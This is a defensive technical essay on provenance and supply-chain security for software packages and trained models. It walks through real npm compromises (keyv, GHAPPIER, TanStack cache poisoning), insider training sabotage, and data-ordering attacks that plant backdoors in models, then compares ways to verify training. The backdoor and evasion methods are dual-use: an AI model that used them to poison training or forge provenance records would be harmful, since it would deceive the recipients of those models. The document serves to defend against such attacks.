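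The provenance record for keyv 6.0.0 is valid. It lists the official repository, the usual release workflow, the tag `v6.0.0` and commit `f97eabc`, which the attacker had pushed. Checking that the commit belonged to `main` would not have helped, because the attacker had moved `main` to the same commit. By 10:28, ten more packages from the same maintainer had followed, also with valid records. At 11:16, Snyk found that npm still installed eight of the eleven compromised versions by default.

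The malware then used stolen credentials to publish itself in other people's packages. By 18:10 UTC, StepSecurity had counted 444 affected packages and 2,212 malicious versions, including the original eleven. Datadog Security Labs found that publishing with stolen npm tokens, the main way the malware spread, produced no provenance records. Refusing packages without a record would therefore have blocked most of the 433 later ones, although this is practical only for packages that normally have one. It would not have blocked any of the original eleven, three of which had around 150 million weekly downloads each.

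Other checks could have exposed the attack. The commit that added the malware was unsigned. Likhith considers this consistent with a stolen token or session rather than the maintainer's usual setup. A rule requiring signed commits would have blocked that commit, but not a second malicious one, which GitHub had signed on behalf of its automation account. Snyk compared the release with the preceding release candidate and found only three differences: two new files and an altered package description that ran one of them at installation. Comparing the two versions before publication would have revealed that a supposedly routine release added an installation program.

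At 09:08 somebody used the maintainer's account to post a warning that automated commits had added unexpected code and that nobody should publish until someone had investigated. Keyv 6.0.0 still came out 27 minutes later, because the workflow did not require approval.

#### The GHAPPIER release of 9 September

The second attack involved dforge-mcp, a much less prominent package that runs as a server for AI tools. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the investigation by the security firm CloudSEK. An attacker used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes. Their first release, 0.2.20, failed to install. The next, 0.2.21, contained GHAPPIER, a program that fetched further malware and eventually gave the attacker remote control of the machine. Version 0.2.21 remained the latest for 35 minutes and 38 seconds.

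This attacker made a three-line edit to the release workflow so that every push to `main` started a release. A second edit 14 minutes later let the workflow publish without human involvement. The resulting provenance record is still in Sigstore's public log and correctly identifies the attacker's commit. CloudSEK suspects that the attacker got access through an infected developer machine but could not confirm it.

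CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever somebody changes what triggers a release workflow. Here the alert would have given the maintainer 14 minutes to act before the workflow could publish. That is enough time for a maintainer at their desk but not for one who is asleep, so requiring a second approval for such changes is safer. If the platform also records what triggered each run, a recipient who expects a deliberate release can reject one triggered by an ordinary push.

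The same alert would not have fired at keyv, because the attacker rewrote a script that the workflow called rather than the workflow file itself. The project kept the number of its default version line in a setting outside the repository, where a commit could not change it. The altered script let a value inside the repository, which the attacker could set, override that setting. An alert therefore has to cover every file that affects a release. For a model, this includes the training configuration and the scripts that convert and upload the weights.

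#### Separating the right to push from the right to publish

In both attacks, permission to push was enough to publish. Since May 2026, npm has offered optional staged publishing, which can separate permission to push from permission to publish. According to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), a maintainer can restrict a workflow so that it only places a version in a queue, where a person must approve it using two-factor authentication.

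Under this arrangement, an attacker with a stolen GitHub session would also have needed the maintainer's npm login and second factor to approve keyv 6.0.0. A legitimate approver would still have had to notice that something was wrong. An unexpected release in the queue is easy to notice, but malicious code inside a planned one is not. Before signing the model, Quillmere's release team should read the list of changes since the last approved commit and confirm that somebody planned the release.

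### What the Source Track adds

The build record identifies the commit but does not show how it entered the repository. The table applies the four levels of SLSA's Source Track to a malicious commit in Quillmere's `main` branch.

| Source Level | What it adds | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version control, with a fixed identifier for every revision | Investigators can refer to the exact code |
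| 2 | A preserved history and a provenance record for each revision | Investigators can establish which account made the change and when |
| 3 | Continuous enforcement of the owner's technical controls | The server refuses a push that breaks a control, such as a required test |
| 4 | Approval by two trusted people | One stolen account is not enough |

Levels 1 and 2 do not keep the commit out. Level 3 keeps it out only if it breaks one of the controls that the repository's owner has chosen. A recipient who wants to know that a second person approved the code should ask for Level 4, or for Level 3 with evidence that review is one of those controls.

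Continuous enforcement matters because administrators can often switch controls off. If someone disables review on `main` for five minutes, pushes `b8e0` and turns review back on, an auditor who checks the settings the next day will find them correct. Evidence tied to each revision exposes the gap, because the source platform cannot truthfully attest that it enforced review for `b8e0`.

To use this evidence for Quillmere's model, a recipient would:

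1. Take the repository and commit from the build record, and refuse the model if the commit, an optional entry, is missing.
2. Obtain the signed source summary for exactly that commit.
3. Check that the signature comes from a source platform they trust.
4. Compare the repository, branch and Source Level with their expectations.

The summary is especially useful when the code is private. Quillmere's customers cannot read its repository, but they can check a signed statement that commit `7c2e` belongs to `main` and that two people approved it. They still have to trust the source platform, because an attacker who controls both Quillmere's Git server and its signing key can produce false summaries. A company that runs its own server should therefore keep the key on a separate system.

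Two-person approval would have blocked the direct pushes to keyv, as long as the attacker could not turn the requirement off. They might well have been able to turn it off, because they were using the account that owned the repositories. If they had, a recipient who demanded a Level 4 summary would have found none for `f97eabc`. Maintainers who work alone are a harder problem, because they have no second person to approve their changes. Recipients who insist on Level 4 will have to do without many small projects or review the code themselves.

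### What reviewers miss

Approval shows that two people agreed to a change, but they may have misunderstood it. The keyv attacker disguised the malicious changes. The malicious commit changed 27 files, most of them with only the one-line version change of a normal release. It included a test asserting that the installation program was supposed to be there, and the attacker deleted the test 21 minutes later. The change to the release script came with a plausible explanation and its own tests. Nobody reviewed these changes before publication, so we don't know whether the disguise would have fooled a reviewer. In the GHAPPIER release, the malicious code was a single line in a 99-kilobyte file.

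Altered training code may be harder still to recognise, because much of what it does is normal. Developers often add terms to a loss function, and often train on modified copies of examples to make a model more robust. The attack that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe combines the two. To recognise it, a reviewer would have to ask why the modified copies are given those particular outputs. Quillmere could require someone who understands the training method to approve any change to the loss, the data loading or the architecture, and could ask the change's author to explain what it should do to the model.

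Rules about reviewers also have gaps. One attacker may control two accounts, or an author may add code after approval. Companies also tend to exempt automation accounts so that routine updates don't have to wait for review. The signed commit that planted malicious files for developers' editing tools in the keyv repository listed GitHub's automation account as its author, so this kind of exemption would have let it through.

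### Searching from the recorded commit

After an attack, investigators can use the recorded commit to find packages that may be affected. Datadog Security Labs traced nine of the malicious packages to one commit and one workflow run, so a single search identified the whole group. But a match doesn't prove that a package is harmful. Between 09:30 and 09:32, after the malware had reached keyv's `main` branch, the project published several related packages that Snyk found to be clean. The attacker had not yet added the malicious files to those packages' own folders.

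Suppose Quillmere discovers `b8e0` three weeks after it entered `main`. Searching the records for that identifier alone would miss most of the damage, because every later commit contains the code until somebody removes it. The company should list all the commits from `b8e0` up to the repair and search for each of them. It should then follow the output digests to other models, including 4-bit versions, and to jobs that resumed from an affected checkpoint. A job that resumed with repaired code may still have inherited the backdoor through the weights, and the only sign of this in its record is the checkpoint listed as an input.

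Sometimes the first sign of a compromise is a model that behaves strangely, and nobody has found a suspicious commit. Quillmere can then compare the records of the last normal version and the first strange one. If the dataset, base model, container and parameters are identical and only the commit differs, the changes between the two commits are the first place to look. An undeclared download could still be responsible if the platform did not confine the job.

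All of this depends on someone still having the code. SLSA describes an attacker who builds from a malicious revision and then erases it from the repository. On the day of the keyv attack, investigators saw the release tag deleted four times, and by the evening the maintainer's account and repositories were no longer available on GitHub. The provenance record still contained `f97eabc`, but that identifier no longer led to any code on GitHub. Quillmere should therefore keep a copy of every commit it trains from, in storage where the people who can push code cannot delete it.

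## Compromised training platforms

A recipient knows only what the training platform recorded about a training run. Quillmere's record for run 4182 lists commit `7c2e` and dataset `d04f`. The signature proves that the platform wrote the record, but the recipient still has to trust that the platform recorded the run correctly and that nobody interfered with it.

SLSA's guidance on assessing platforms describes two ways to abuse that trust. An attacker can tamper with a legitimate run, whose record already matches what recipients expect. At Quillmere, for example, the attacker could change the weights in memory while the official job is running. Alternatively, the attacker can start their own run and falsify its record, for example by training from `nightowl/summariser` and getting the platform to sign a record that lists `quillmere/summariser`.

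### What Build Level 3 adds to Level 2

At Build Level 2, the platform must have some control that stops its users from altering the record, but the specification sets no minimum strength for that control. It only has to deter people who would risk their job or a lawsuit by getting around it. Level 2 is still useful, because a stranger who publishes a look-alike package cannot produce a record that lists the official repository. However, Level 2 does not require the platform to isolate runs from one another.

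At Level 3, the platform has to guarantee the following, even between two runs by the same team:

- A run cannot reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs the records.
- Two runs that overlap in time cannot influence each other, for example by altering each other's memory.
- A run cannot leave anything behind that affects a later run, so every run starts in a fresh environment.
- A run cannot put false entries into a cache that another run uses.
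- Nobody can influence a run remotely through a service the platform opens, unless the platform records every such interaction as an external parameter.

Keeping the key out of reach protects the record from forgery. The remaining rules protect the model, because even an accurate record doesn't help if another job has swapped the files that the run reads. According to SLSA, a recipient at Level 2 trusts every developer who can influence the pipeline, while a recipient at Level 3 trusts the platform.

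Level 3 only ensures that a well-intentioned run executes securely. It would not stop Quillmere's own script from downloading poisoned examples.

### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of TanStack's security advisory, the attacker did not modify the workflow that publishes the packages. They did not need permission to push to the official repository either. The attack went through these steps:

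1. TanStack had an automated check that ran code from any proposed change with the privileges of the official repository. The day before the release, the attacker proposed a change from a fork, and the check ran the malicious code in it.
2. The malicious code wrote altered files to a cache that the release workflow also used.
3. After maintainers merged some unrelated changes, the release workflow restored the altered files from the cache. The malware in them read the run's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish to npm.

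The identity token is a short-lived credential that shows outside services which workflow is running. Sigstore accepted it just as it would have from the real release step, so the malicious packages received valid provenance records. The records correctly identified the repository, the workflow and the branch. In the keyv attack, investigators could follow the recorded commit to the malicious code, but TanStack's official source was clean, so anyone who read the recorded commit would have found nothing wrong.

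SLSA identifies three rule violations: one run poisoned another's cache, the release run could access the signing identity, and the attacker's code persisted from one run to the next. The malware also stole credentials from the machines of people who installed the packages and used those credentials to spread. It reached more than 170 packages, including the AI packages mistralai and guardrails-ai.

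### Did the attack defeat Level 3?

The Hacker News quoted Ashish Kurmi, a researcher at StepSecurity, as saying the malicious packages carried "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations". If he were right, the highest existing level would have failed. The SLSA project replied that the attestations were valid but that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, because the platform did not isolate its runs.

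The reply is correct about the level. The `builder.id`, which determines the level, identified GitHub's standard hosted machines. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so GitHub's machines can produce records at either level.

But part of the argument is true by definition. A platform on which one run can poison another's cache does not meet Level 3, so no cache-poisoning attack could count as a failure of Level 3. Being able to tell which platforms meet the rules matters more to a recipient. A researcher at a security company got this wrong about one of the world's most widely used platforms, so a recipient should ask for the platform's own documentation and not rely on a level quoted in the press.

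SLSA also concedes several points:

- A recipient who compared the builder, repository and workflow with their expectations would have accepted the malicious packages.
- Once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted workflow, no rule about the resulting record can repair the damage.
- SLSA does not assess whether a workflow's triggers are safe. The same mistake could expose publishing passwords, whatever the Build Level.
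- When developers adopt GitHub's shared workflow, they transfer their trust to whoever controls it.

A team that repairs only one of the broken rules, by moving its signing key out of reach, remains exposed. If TanStack's release run had been unable to reach the token but the cache had still been open to outsiders, the malware would have depended on the workflow's own publishing step. That step would probably not have run, because the malware had broken the tests that came before it. But if a more careful attacker had written malware that passed the tests, the workflow would have packaged the altered files itself, and the platform would have signed an accurate record for them.

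### Packages published from failed runs

Both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed. The tests caught a problem, but the malware had already published the packages with the stolen token. Standard tools for verifying SLSA records do not check whether a run succeeded. SLSA argues that an alert for any package published from a failed run would have exposed the attack within minutes.

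TanStack had no such alert. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that outside researchers found the attack about 20 minutes after the packages appeared, and that TanStack learned of it from them. SLSA estimates that an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours, which is hard to reconcile with discovery after 20 minutes unless most of the delay came afterwards, while npm was removing the packages. TanStack acknowledged that the attack might have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken the tests.

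The same check works for models. A model published from a failed training run is cause for alarm, though the failure alone is not, because faulty hardware often crashes training jobs. Quillmere can have its control plane withhold the signed record until the job has ended successfully. Its release team can also compare the upload time with the finish time in the record's `metadata`, if the platform fills it in. If the upload came first, the team should withdraw the model until it has an explanation. These measures would not stop an attacker who lets the job finish normally.

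### Repairs to the cache

Until June 2026, a GitHub job that an outsider could trigger was able to write to the shared cache of the default branch, usually `main`. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that such jobs can now only read it. Jobs that start after a push or on a schedule can still write. The change disrupts little, because an affected job logs a warning and continues without saving anything. A team that still wants a cache for that job has to fill it from a separate, trusted job.

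Earlier that month, GitHub (2026) had changed its standard step for downloading code, which now blocks common forms of the pattern that let the attacker in, though projects can opt out. These repairs close the route the attacker took, but they do not satisfy the Level 3 rule on caches, which applies to all runs. An attacker with a stolen developer account can still push a commit that starts a job to poison the cache for the next release. According to heise online's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack also switched off all its caches.

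trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* adds that GitHub's audit log did not record the write to the cache by default. The most important step of the attack was therefore missing from the place where an investigator would look first. A training platform should log every write to a cache together with the number of the run that made it.

### An ordinary GPU cluster as a training platform

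Many teams train on a cluster, a group of machines with graphics processors (GPUs) that runs jobs for several teams at once. Suppose Quillmere moved the summariser's fine-tuning job from its own platform to a cluster shared with its research teams. Operators usually set up such clusters for speed and convenience, and several common practices conflict with Level 3. The costs in the table are rough estimates for a job like Quillmere's.

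| Common practice | Level 3 rule it breaks | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs can write to the same storage | No influence between runs | Read-only inputs and a private output folder for each run | Storage space and copying time |
| Jobs share caches of packages and prepared data | No false cache entries | Only the control plane writes to the cache, or release jobs do without it | Repeated downloads and preparation |
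| Jobs share machines, or start on machines that nobody has wiped | No influence between runs | Whole machines and a clean system for each run | Idle GPUs |
| Engineers log in to running jobs | No unrecorded outside influence | No logins, or a record of every session | Slower debugging |
| Jobs resume from a shared checkpoint folder | No influence on later runs | A digest check before loading | Seconds to minutes per restart |
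| The job holds the signing credential | No access to secrets | The control plane signs after the job ends | Changes to the scheduling software |

#### Storage and caches

On shared storage, another team's experiment might be able to replace some of Quillmere's letters after the control plane has computed `d04f`. The dataset digest already requires a private copy, which prevents this. Quillmere's copy is small, because Heron-7B takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and the letters take up far less.

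A pretraining dataset may fill hundreds of terabytes, so storing a separate copy for every run would be expensive. The operator can instead give each run a frozen, read-only snapshot of the data, which many storage systems can create without duplicating the files.

Caches are easier to overlook. A job must tokenize the letters before training, and a cluster may save the result so that later jobs can skip this step. Suppose it saves the result as `letters-v3`. An attacker's job could store altered text under that name, and Quillmere's release job would load it without opening the original letters. The record would still list `d04f`, and the original letters would still match it.

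SLSA recommends identifying each cache entry by all its inputs. For prepared text, these would include the digests of the dataset, the tokenizer and the preparation script. An attacker who can write to the cache could still save altered text under the correct identifier, so either the control plane must be the only writer or each entry needs its own Level 3 record. Quillmere has only 1,200 files and should prepare them again for each release. Preparing data for a large pretraining run takes a lot of work, so the team should keep the prepared data and give it its own record, as Quillmere did with the anonymised letters.

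#### Machines and networks

Software has to keep apart two jobs that share a machine, so it is safer to give a release job the whole machine. Quillmere's job needs eight GPUs and would use all of an eight-GPU machine, but a job that needs two would leave six idle.

The machine also has to start each run free of malicious changes. One of SLSA's examples is a malicious run that replaces a standard build tool, so that the next run on the same machine uses the attacker's version. Reinstalling the system between runs removes the replaced tool. If reinstalling takes fifteen minutes, it adds about 8% to a three-hour fine-tuning job and almost nothing to a three-week one. It does not remove malicious changes to the machine's firmware, the software built into its hardware. Detecting those changes requires hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software the machine started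 with.

When a job runs on several machines, SLSA treats them all as one environment. The operator then has to wipe every machine and prevent other jobs from reaching the network connections the machines use to exchange results.

#### Logins, long jobs and checkpoints

Engineers like to log in to a running job to find out why it has slowed down or why the error is rising. Under Level 3, the platform must block or record these logins, just as it must for data added to a running job. The simplest solution is to export measurements from the job and block all logins. An engineer who needs to experiment can start a second job from a copy of the checkpoint, but this uses extra GPU time and slows the diagnosis.

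No rule limits how long a job may run, but an attacker who gets into a three-week job has up to three weeks to use that access. The operator cannot easily install security updates while the machines are training, though they can stop the job at a checkpoint, update the machines and resume. A long job also needs long-lived credentials or ones that the platform renews. Those credentials should only allow the job to read its own inputs and write its own output.

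An attacker who can write to the checkpoint folder could also replace `a7f1` before run 4183 resumes from it. The control plane can detect this by comparing the checkpoint's digest with the one in the first run's record before starting the job.

The check takes little time. A checkpoint of a model with seven billion weights is 98 gigabytes if it stores 14 bytes per weight, including the optimiser's running averages. At the speeds Meiklejohn and colleagues measured when they signed models, computing its digest would take between five seconds and a minute and a half.

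#### A separate area for release jobs

Quillmere can reserve one machine for release jobs instead of applying all these repairs to the whole cluster. The research teams can then keep their working habits, and giving the machine its own `builder.id` lets customers refuse models from the rest of the cluster. If a release job takes six hours once a week, the reserved machine would be idle more than 96% of the time. The operator can lend it to the research teams and wipe it before each release. This loses little security if the wipe is thorough.

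### Insiders and administrators

In August 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed an intern who had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, according to a company statement quoted in Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*. ByteDance later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. TechNode (2024) reports the company's allegation that he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources.

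ByteDance said that the former intern had not affected its official projects. Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* notes that the company also dismissed rumours of losses involving millions of dollars and thousands of GPUs. This account comes from ByteDance, which is suing him.

The reports do not explain where the intern made his changes, and a provenance record would have been useful in some places and useless in others. At Quillmere, the possibilities would look like this:

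| What the insider changes | Record at Level 2 | Record at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the repository | The commit with the change | The commit with the change |
| The job's copy of the code on shared storage | Possibly only the clean commit | The clean commit, but isolation prevents the change |
| The running job, through a login | Possibly nothing | The session, as an external parameter |

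A provenance record also helps only if there is a model to check. An insider who crashes training jobs or wastes weeks of computing time may keep the company from ever publishing one, and SLSA's guidance excludes attacks on a platform's availability. Logs of who accessed which job and when would have helped ByteDance's managers more than a provenance record.

The people who operate the platform are harder to guard against than its users. An on-call engineer may be able to log in to any machine to repair it, and could use that access to alter a run. Outsiders can gain the same power, as when attackers compromised the build platform of the software company SolarWinds and installed a program that inserted malicious code during each build. Higher Build Levels make it harder to install such a program and keep it in place, but no level guarantees that an administrator is honest.

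SLSA therefore calls for recipients to assess the platform itself. It suggests asking how many employees have privileged access, whether a second person has to approve the use of that access, and how long a compromised environment could remain active. The operator can answer these questions or hire an auditor to do so. For a model used in a hospital, an auditor's answers are worth paying for, since the operator has an interest in a good result.

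### Choosing the order of the data

An attacker on the training platform can influence a model without altering any code or data. Training programs usually divide the dataset into small batches and process them in random order. After each batch, the optimiser adjusts the weights left by the previous one, so the trained model depends slightly on the order.

A model with a single weight shows how the order of batches affects training. Suppose the weight starts at 0. Batch A moves it a tenth of the way towards 1, and batch B moves it four tenths of the way towards −1. If A comes first, the weight goes to 0.1 and then to −0.34. If B comes first, it goes to −0.4 and then to −0.26. If each batch's adjustment were computed from the starting weight, the result would be −0.3 in either order. The two actual results each differ from −0.3 by 0.04, in opposite directions, because of the order alone. This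 difference grows with the square of the learning rate, and an attacker can try to make it accumulate over thousands of batches.

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2021) tested how much damage this could do. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard method of training in batches. The attacker cannot see the model, so during the first pass through the data they train a small substitute on the same batches. After that, they use the substitute's errors to estimate which examples are difficult for the real model, and supply the data in a harmful order, such as all the easy examples first.

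On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the normal model classified 90.5% of the test images correctly. When the attacker rearranged whole batches, accuracy fell to between 78% and 80%. When they rearranged individual images, the best models reached 26% to 31%, but those came from the first pass, before the attack had begun, and later versions did little better than guessing. Rearranging whole batches had almost no effect on a model that classified news articles, but rearranging individual articles reduced its accuracy from 91% to as little as 57%.

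The backdoor version of the attack is more dangerous to recipients, because a publisher would notice a collapse in accuracy and would not release the model. The attacker first works out how a batch of poisoned examples would change the weights. They then search the real dataset for a combination of genuine examples that would change the weights in nearly the same way, and supply those instead. In a test on CIFAR-10, ordinary data poisoning produced a backdoor that worked 99% of the time. A backdoor made with only genuine images worked 91% of the time if the attacker could see the model and 68% if they could not, though both figures varied widely between runs.

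These were small classifiers, so the results do not establish that the attack would work on a language model like Heron-7B. A pretraining job may also go through most of its data only once, which would leave no later pass to manipulate. But an attacker who controls the storage could read the dataset in advance, and Quillmere's fine-tuning job makes three passes over its data.

Shumailov and colleagues list several places where the attacker's program could sit. The place determines whether Quillmere's record would change:

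| Where the attacker changes the order | Effect on the record |
|---|---|
| The part of the training script that selects examples | A different commit |
| A data-loading library in the container | A different container digest |
| The operating system of the training machine | Probably none |
| The storage system or the disk | None |

In the last two cases, the seed is correct, and so is the dataset digest, because every letter is genuine. Seed 17 determines which letter the training script requests at each step. If the script requests letter 212 and the storage system returns letter 873, the record doesn't show the substitution.

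Quillmere could detect the substitution by logging the digest of each letter as it arrives. Anyone with the training code and the seed can work out the intended order, then use the dataset's list of file digests to find which digest should appear at each step. If each of the 1,200 files holds one letter, three passes produce 3,600 log entries, which a program can compare with the expected digests in moments. The record can list the log's digest under `byproducts`.

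The log exposes a storage system that supplies the wrong data, but it is much weaker against an attacker who controls the training machine's operating system. That attacker could give the correct letter to the logging program and a different one to the training program, and the log would still match the intended order.

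## Checking that the recorded computation took place

Isolation makes a training run harder to tamper with, but the platform still writes the provenance record of its own work. An attacker who controls a training machine's operating system can make even a very detailed log false. Ruling this out requires checking the computation itself. The table compares four ways to do that.

| Method | What a successful check establishes | Main cost | Model size |
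|---|---|---|---|
| Re-derivation: repeat the step independently and compare the results | The recorded inputs and settings produce exactly this file | As much computing as the original step, and access to every input | Shown for the quantization of a model with 7 billion parameters |
| Training transcript, checked in part | The checked parts match the declared data and settings | From about 1% extra computing to a fifth more training time | Shown for training runs of up to 2 billion parameters |
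| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Every step followed the declared procedure on data the trainer had fixed in advance | Up to 15 minutes of extra computing per training step, even for a small network | Shown for about 10 million parameters |
| Hardware attestation | An approved program ran on protected hardware | Suitable chips, and trust in their manufacturer | Limited by what the protected chips can hold |

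None of these methods checks whether the inputs are safe. If the training code contains a malicious commit that two people approved, an independent run of the same code will produce the same backdoor, and a proof that the code ran correctly will still be valid. The methods are for cases where the record lists harmless inputs but the platform did something else with them.

### Repeating the run

Software engineers already use re-derivation on a large scale. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that over 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux-based operating system, are identical when the project builds them twice in deliberately different environments. Independent rebuilders can also build a package from its published source on their own machines. SLSA notes that the poisoned cache in the TanStack attack would not have reached those machines, so a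 clean rebuild would have differed from the malicious package.

For models, the main obstacles are the amount of computing required and access. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) notes that repeating a whole training run takes as much computing as the original, and that developers are unlikely to reveal their data, weights and settings. Quillmere's customers can't expect to receive 1,200 discharge letters, even anonymised ones, but Quillmere could give an auditor access to the letters under contract.

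Repeating Quillmere's own job takes little compute. If each file holds one letter, a batch size of 64 gives 19 batches per pass and 57 steps in three passes. The company could run every release job again on a platform with different administrators. The second run should read the letters from a separate copy, because a compromised storage system could supply the same wrong letters to both runs. If the results match, an attacker would have had to compromise both platforms in the same way. Quillmere could not afford to repeat the pretraining of Heron-7B, however.

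### Why two honest runs differ

Two training runs with the same code, data and seed often end with slightly different weights, even if nobody tampered with either run. Computers store weights as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round the result of each operation, so the answer can depend on the order of the operations. For example, a computer that keeps three digits might add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and then rounds 1.008 up to 1.01.

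A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition affects how the result is rounded. The order can change with the type of chip, the software version or the number of machines, and sometimes between runs. Small rounding differences can grow with each training step, so a verifier who compares digests cannot tell whether a mismatch comes from rounding or from a backdoor.

Several remedies exist:

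- **Fix the environment.** The second run uses the same chips, drivers, software and number of machines, and switches on the training framework's deterministic mode, which is usually slower. The record has to include these details, so the platform must fill in the optional `internalParameters`.
- **Control the rounding.** For some computations, one setting makes different platforms agree. For training, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, mention work by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) on making runs repeatable enough for an auditor to replay them.
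- **Accept small differences.** The checker sets a tolerance based on how far honest runs diverge. An attacker can then change the weights by less than the tolerance.

### Checking parts of a training transcript

A training transcript contains a run's settings, its data in the order of use, and checkpoints saved along the way. A checker can repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next and compare the result with the saved checkpoint, without repeating the whole run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tested this approach on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. The model was trained for 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint saved every 1,000.

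The checker does not require an exact match, because hardware noise makes repeated runs differ slightly. It measures the distance between the repeated checkpoint and the reported one, and divides it by the average distance the two runs moved from their common starting point. If the weights moved about 10 units and the two results are 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. The checker accepts the segment if the error is below the tolerance.

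Repeating segments takes a lot of computing, so a checker can also apply a less demanding test to all of them. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than other text. The checker measures how much the model's error on the declared data falls during each segment, compared with its error on text held back from training. If the expected improvement is missing, the trainer probably invented the checkpoint or skipped some of the data. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% of the computing used for the original run. The effect also appeared in Pythia, a family of open models, and was clearer at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million.

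A dishonest trainer might instead look for a harmless dataset that really would produce the same final weights. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the random seed from the digests of the training data. Changing one character of the data changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of the examples. The trainer therefore can't design examples to push the weights in a chosen direction, because they don't know what the weights will be when the examples come up. Deriving the seed this way also limits the data-ordering attack of Shumailov and colleagues, but the memory test only shows whether an example appeared in the right segment. A checker would have to repeat the segment to detect reordering within it.

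The method is weakest against backdoors, which are the main concern here. The memory test cannot find undeclared examples, because the checker doesn't know which examples to test. Repeating the affected segment did reveal them, even when the extra data was only 5% and came from a different source, but the checker first has to choose that segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet detect small additions of data or small changes to the weights, either of which an attacker can use to insert a backdoor. Their method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training data depends on the model's own behaviour.

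#### How many segments to check

Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and an attacker has altered 100 of them. A check of one random segment misses the alterations 99% of the time, so the chance that *k* independent checks all miss is 0.99 to the power of *k*. This chance falls below 5% after 299 checks. If the checker never picks the same segment twice, 294 are enough. Either way, the checker repeats about 3% of the run.

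If the attacker has altered only one segment, the checker needs 9,500 checks for the same 95% chance of finding it, which is almost as much work as repeating the whole run. Spot checks therefore work well against a trainer who cheats throughout a run but are unlikely to catch an attacker who needs only a brief intervention.

The calculation also assumes that repeating an altered segment reveals the change, and that nobody can predict which segments the checker will pick. The trainer should hand over the digests of all the checkpoints before the checker chooses, so the trainer can't prepare convincing versions of the chosen segments afterwards.

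#### Checking individual steps

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that randomly checks individual training steps. For each step, the system stores fingerprints of the batch, the optimiser's state and the weights before and after. A program on the training machine repeats about 1% of the steps and adds the results to a signed chain of entries. For models with up to 2 billion parameters on two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. Checking the finished chain takes far less computation than repeating the training run.

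The system almost always detected added, removed and substituted data at the rates that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning, but in these tests the researchers spread the changes evenly over the run. If the program repeats only 1% of the steps, an attacker who needs to alter just one step has a 99% chance that the program will not repeat it. Quillmere's job has only 57 steps, and the program would repeat none of them 56% of the time, so Quillmere should repeat every step.

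The program that repeats the steps runs on the trainer's own machine, so a dishonest trainer could try to alter it. Liu and Sharma disguise its code to make this difficult and assume that the trainer cannot forge its results. That assumption may be reasonable for a leaderboard of research models, one use they propose, but it is weak for an administrator who controls the machine and has months to study the program. The same design could use a cryptographic proof instead, but they chose disguised code because it is faster.

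### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A proof of training involves three steps:

1. The trainer publishes commitments to the dataset and the weights. These are short values that fix the contents without revealing them.
2. The trainer translates every training step into equations that link the batch, the model's error, the adjustments and the new weights.
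3. The trainer produces a proof that the committed data and weights satisfy all the equations. Anyone can check it without seeing either.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that would rule out using examples from outside the permitted data, skipping or reordering updates, and changing the settings. With such a proof, Quillmere's customers could confirm that the company had trained on the declared letters in the declared order, without reading any of them. But they would also learn how Quillmere trains. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs do not hide the training procedure, which many companies treat as a trade secret.

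The main problem is the amount of computation needed to prove that training took place as recorded. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, training is much harder to prove than a single use of a finished model because it takes many steps, each of which depends on the one before, and often involves randomness. Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, took 882 seconds to prove each training step of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, according to Liang and colleagues. Checking the proof took 0.13 seconds.

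Another system, *zkDL* (2023), uses GPUs to produce its proofs. Liu and Sharma say it takes less than a second per step for 10 million parameters, but they still consider such methods too slow to be practical. Heron-7B is about 700 times as large. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, the proofs for Quillmere's 57 steps would take about 11 hours at zkDL's speed and more than a year at Kaizen's. Even these estimates may be too low, because zkDL was designed around ReLU, a very simple function. Language models also use softmax, which took up more than half of the proving time when Liang and colleagues measured the components of four language models.

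The most realistic near-term use is fine-tuning with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the base model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this the natural starting point because only the adapter changes at each training step.

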